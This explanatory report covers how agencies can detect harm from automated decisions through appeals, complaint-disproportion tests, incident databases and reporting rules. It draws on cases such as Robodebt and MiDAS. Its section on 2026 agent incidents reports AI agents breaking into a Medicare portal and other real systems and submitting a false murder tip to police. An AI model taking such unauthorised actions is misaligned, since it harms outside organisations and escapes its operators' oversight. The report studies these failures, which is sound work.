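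The reversal rate can also fall without the system making fewer mistakes. If the agency puts the appeal instructions on the first page of its letter, appeals might double to 6,000 and reversals rise to 1,800. The reversal rate would then fall to 30%, which would look like an improvement in the system. The system would still make as many mistakes as before, but 600 more people would get their money.

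Appeals are more useful for finding causes. If 300 of the 1,200 reversals involve the faulty scanner software, and the people it affected appealed at the average rate of one in five, about 1,500 claimants lost money because of it. The agency has to find the other 1,200 claimants in its log, since most of them won't come forward.

### When one segment complains more than its share

Reports can also point to a badly served segment. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that needs only two figures for each group: its share of everyone the system handles and its share of the reports. The test flags a group when there is enough evidence that

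share of reports > β × share of population

where β is a factor that the analyst chooses. Minority-language claimants receive 2% of the agency's denials. With β at 1.75, the test would flag them once the evidence showed that they send more than 3.5% of the complaints.

Complaints arrive one at a time, so the test has to allow constant looking. One version uses a betting stake, like the anytime-valid test of the error rate. Each report multiplies a group's stake by

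1 + λ × (z − β × share of population)

where z is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if not, and the software adjusts λ between 0 and 1 as it goes. With λ at 1, a complaint from the minority-language segment multiplies its stake by 1.965, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.965. For ten segments and a 5% chance of any false alarm, the stake has to reach 200. If the segment sent 7% of complaints, that would take nearly 400 complaints on average.

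A group may send more reports because it suffers more harm or because it complains more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of harms. It follows that

share of reports / share of population = (group's ratio / average ratio) × relative risk

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, its relative risk is at least β / b. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, that gives 1.4, so the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. If b could be as high as 2, the limit drops to 0.875 and the group might suffer less harm than average.

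The test can also miss harm to a group that complains too little. In June the system wrongly denies 240 minority-language claims, which is 8% of the segment's denials and twice the average rate. If only 24 of those claimants appeal, they account for 2% of the 1,200 reversals. That equals the segment's share of all denials, so the test doesn't flag the segment.

A second formula gives a minimum for the group's rate of harm itself:

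rate of harm ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

Here t is how often harmed members of the group report and f is how often unharmed members do, both as multiples of the population's average reporting rate. In an example from the paper, β is 1.5, t is 2 and f is 1, so at least half the group suffered harm. The figure is much lower for the agency's appeals. Overall, 2% of denied claimants appeal, including 20% of those wrongly denied and 1.25% of the rest, so t is 10 and f is 0.625. A segment with 1.5 times its share of appeals would then have a wrong-denial rate of at least 9.3%. The same excess of reports can therefore imply a minimum rate of 50% or 9%, depending on t and f, which can't be determined from the reports alone.

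### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues ran the test on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2, assuming that no group sends false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. Besides the betting version, they tried two that compare each group's report count with a limit. One of these two is faster, but its error guarantee is only approximate.

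| Version | Men aged 18–29 flagged after | Boys aged 12–17 flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Count, approximate guarantee | 34 reports (22 February 2021) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Count, full guarantee | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |

The result for boys came later partly because the US authorised a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 only in May. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk. The test might have found this with less data, but hindsight helped, since the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. Reporting was also probably more even than it would be for benefit denials, because US rules require manufacturers and health workers to report, while a claimant has to act alone.

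The second test used 2019 mortgage data from three large US lenders. The harm was being refused a mortgage despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and the groups were 115 combinations of race, sex and age. Nobody had collected complaints, so Dai and colleagues simulated them in three patterns. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting version raised its first alarm, with the true relative risk of the flagged group in brackets.

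| β | Financially healthy applicants report most | Everyone refused reports | Financially healthy applicants report least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The betting version flagged groups with a clearly raised risk under every pattern. The approximate count did worse. When β was 1.6 and healthy applicants reported least, it needed only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

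Inferring harm from reports depends entirely on the assumption about who reports. In the most favourable reporting pattern, the highest report-to-incidence ratio for any group was 1.4 times the average, and in the other two it was 2.3 and 2.7 times. Assuming a limit of 1.25 would have been wrong in all three. Because the researchers had data on every application, they could check that the flagged groups really had a higher risk. An operator with only complaints couldn't do this. A newspaper article that prompted one community to complain could also set off the alarm, even if the system hadn't changed.

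### Measuring who reports

The agency can estimate how often wrongly denied claimants appeal by reviewing a random sample of denials whose 90-day appeal period has passed. In a sample of 5,000, clerks would find about 200 wrong denials and could check how many of those claimants had appealed. If 40 had, the appeal rate would be 20%, give or take 5.5 percentage points.

For the minority-language segment, 500 reviews would find about 40 wrong denials. If four of those claimants had appealed, the appeal rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Six months of these samples would reduce the margin to about 4 points. Clerks could also phone the people who didn't appeal, pay them what the agency owes and ask what stopped them. These calls would replace the invented numbers in the first table with real ones, at least for the people the clerks reached.

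### Harm that courts and journalists exposed

In 2016, under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency began checking the income people had reported each fortnight against their yearly income from the tax office, spread evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then drew benefits and earned nothing in the second, averaging put $1,000 into every fortnight. They then appeared to have 13 fortnights of undeclared income, even though they had reported everything correctly. People had to disprove the resulting debts themselves.

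In a 2019 Federal Court case, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was not valid. When the court approved a class settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that lawyers in the social services department had advised against averaging in 2014, and that tribunal members had set aside individual debts because of it from 2017. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so each ruling settled only one person's debt while the scheme continued.

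In the Netherlands, appeals gave false reassurance about childcare benefit decisions. The tax authority reclaimed benefits from tens of thousands of families, in many cases demanding back a whole year's money because a small payment was missing. It also used a risk model, with nationality as one factor, to choose applications for checks. The highest administrative court upheld the authority's strict reading of the law until October 2019, so its record in court would have suggested that most decisions were right. A parents' lawyer, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and members of parliament exposed the affair, and the government resigned in January 2021. The authority's files included a 2017 memo in which one of its lawyers advised compensating a group of parents. The risk model's records were less helpful because, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials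 who checked high-risk applications didn't learn why the model had selected them.

From 2013, the MiDAS system at Michigan's unemployment agency sent questionnaires to people it flagged for possible fraud, often through online accounts they no longer used. If they didn't answer, it could record them as having committed fraud. Some people found out only when the state took their tax refund. After lawsuits and press reports, the state reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. Until then, the agency's records had not distinguished unanswered questionnaires from confirmed fraud.

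### Late discovery of agents' actions in 2026

An AI agent can affect an organisation that has no dealings with the agent's operator and no reason to suspect that an AI system is involved. News of two cases from 2026 took almost the same time to reach the affected organisations.

| | Medicare statistics portal | Philadelphia police website |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 19 June | 18 July |
| The operator finds out | By 12 August (day 54) | 28 September (day 72) |
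| The operator tells the organisation | 10 September (day 83) | 7 October (day 81) |
| What the organisation had noticed | Nothing | Nothing; a filter had marked the tip as spam |

In the Australian case, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Four weeks later, it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

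Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they can currently choose whether to report such breaches, and the government plans to make reporting compulsory (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). A legal duty alone might not make reports prompt. Services Australia already has to report serious data breaches to the privacy regulator, but auditors found that it reported 117 of 165 at least 50 days after becoming aware of them (iTnews' *Services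 Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*).

In the police case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as instructed, when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* gives the dates and reports that police called the delay unacceptable. Police found the tip in the website's records after Anthropic told them about it, Anderson (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. The spam filter had kept the tip from investigators, which prevented harm but also meant that no detective could question it.

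Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Both cases are therefore better evidence that discovery was slow than that the damage was serious.

Even an operator with the relevant logs can overlook an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, which found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, though a Claude model reviewing Claude's actions may share some of its blind spots.

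### Incident databases and reporting duties

Public databases collect reports about many systems, while the law requires certain companies to report certain events. Sidhu and colleagues compare their definitions.

| Scheme | What counts | Source of reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Anyone | None |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Harm that has happened | News media | None |
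| AIAAIC Repository | A public event that causes or could cause harm | News media and the public | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control that causes death or injury | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

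New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. The Medicare breach and the false tip probably wouldn't qualify under that definition, because nobody was hurt and neither case clearly involved a model deceiving its developer to escape control.

A deployer can use the public databases to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere, but not to calculate how often a type of system fails, because nobody knows how many decisions those systems made in total. More entries about benefits systems could mean that the systems are worse or that journalists are paying more attention to them. Dai and colleagues similarly exclude such catalogues from their method, because their test needs individual reports about one system and a known population of people it handled. Counts by type of harm are also unreliable. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them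 to every entry.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But this year's amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a developer might argue that it has no high-risk system to report on yet. Deployers' duty under Article 26 to tell the developer about a serious incident also starts later.

One wrong denial probably wouldn't be a serious incident under Article 73. A pattern of denials that discriminated against an ethnic group might be, as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must also meet a deadline that starts when it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If all 4,800 claimants stay silent and the agency never samples its denials, nobody becomes aware and the deadline never starts.

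### Showing that a decision caused a harm

Suppose the system denies a valid claim on 3 March, the landlord evicts the claimant on 20 May and the panel overturns the denial on 1 June. To show that the denial caused the eviction, an investigator must establish that the agency withheld the money, that the claimant fell behind on rent afterwards, and that they would have kept the flat if the agency had paid. An eviction notice from February would be strong evidence against a link. If the arrears began in April and the missing support would have covered them, the link is much more convincing. If the claimant also lost a job in April, both events may have contributed.

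Documents from one case seldom settle what would have happened otherwise, so the investigator needs a comparison. Say that 9% of wrongly denied claimants lose their home within six months, compared with 3% of similar claimants who got their money. If the two groups are alike in other ways, at least

(9% − 3%) / 9% = 67%

of the evictions among the wrongly denied would not have happened without the denial. A civil court that asks whether the denial more likely than not caused an eviction could take this figure into account, but it is an average. It doesn't identify which evictions the denials caused, and a claimant who was already deep in debt differs from the average.

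Finding similar claimants to compare is difficult because people whose valid claims are denied may already be worse off than those whose valid claims are paid, for example if their paperwork is in disorder. The agency's fixed threshold helps because a valid claim that scores 0.81 differs little from one that scores 0.79, but the system denies the first and pays the second. According to the calibration table, about 2,100 denials a month with scores between 0.80 and 0.85 are wrong, which is enough for a useful comparison. The result would apply only to claims near the threshold, and clerks would have to establish which claims on each side were valid.

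Randomised exceptions would give a clearer answer. In a year, the agency would pay about 720 valid claims that the system would otherwise have denied. At the rates above, about 22 of those claimants would lose their homes, compared with 65 if the agency had denied their claims.

In practice, much of this evidence is missing. The agency may have deleted the system's input, and without detailed logs nobody can attribute the denial to a particular step. The agency also holds no rent accounts, bank statements or medical records, so it can't tell whether the claimant already had money or health problems before March. Landlords and hospitals hold some of these records but usually don't know about the denial. When a harm is too diffuse for anyone to report, there is no individual case to investigate.

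The agency could fill part of the gap by asking each person who wins an appeal whether they missed rent, borrowed money or postponed treatment, and on what dates. That would take a few minutes per person and produce up to 1,200 answers a month. People who manage to appeal may cope better than those who don't, so clerks should also ask the same questions of the wrongly denied claimants they find in the random sample.
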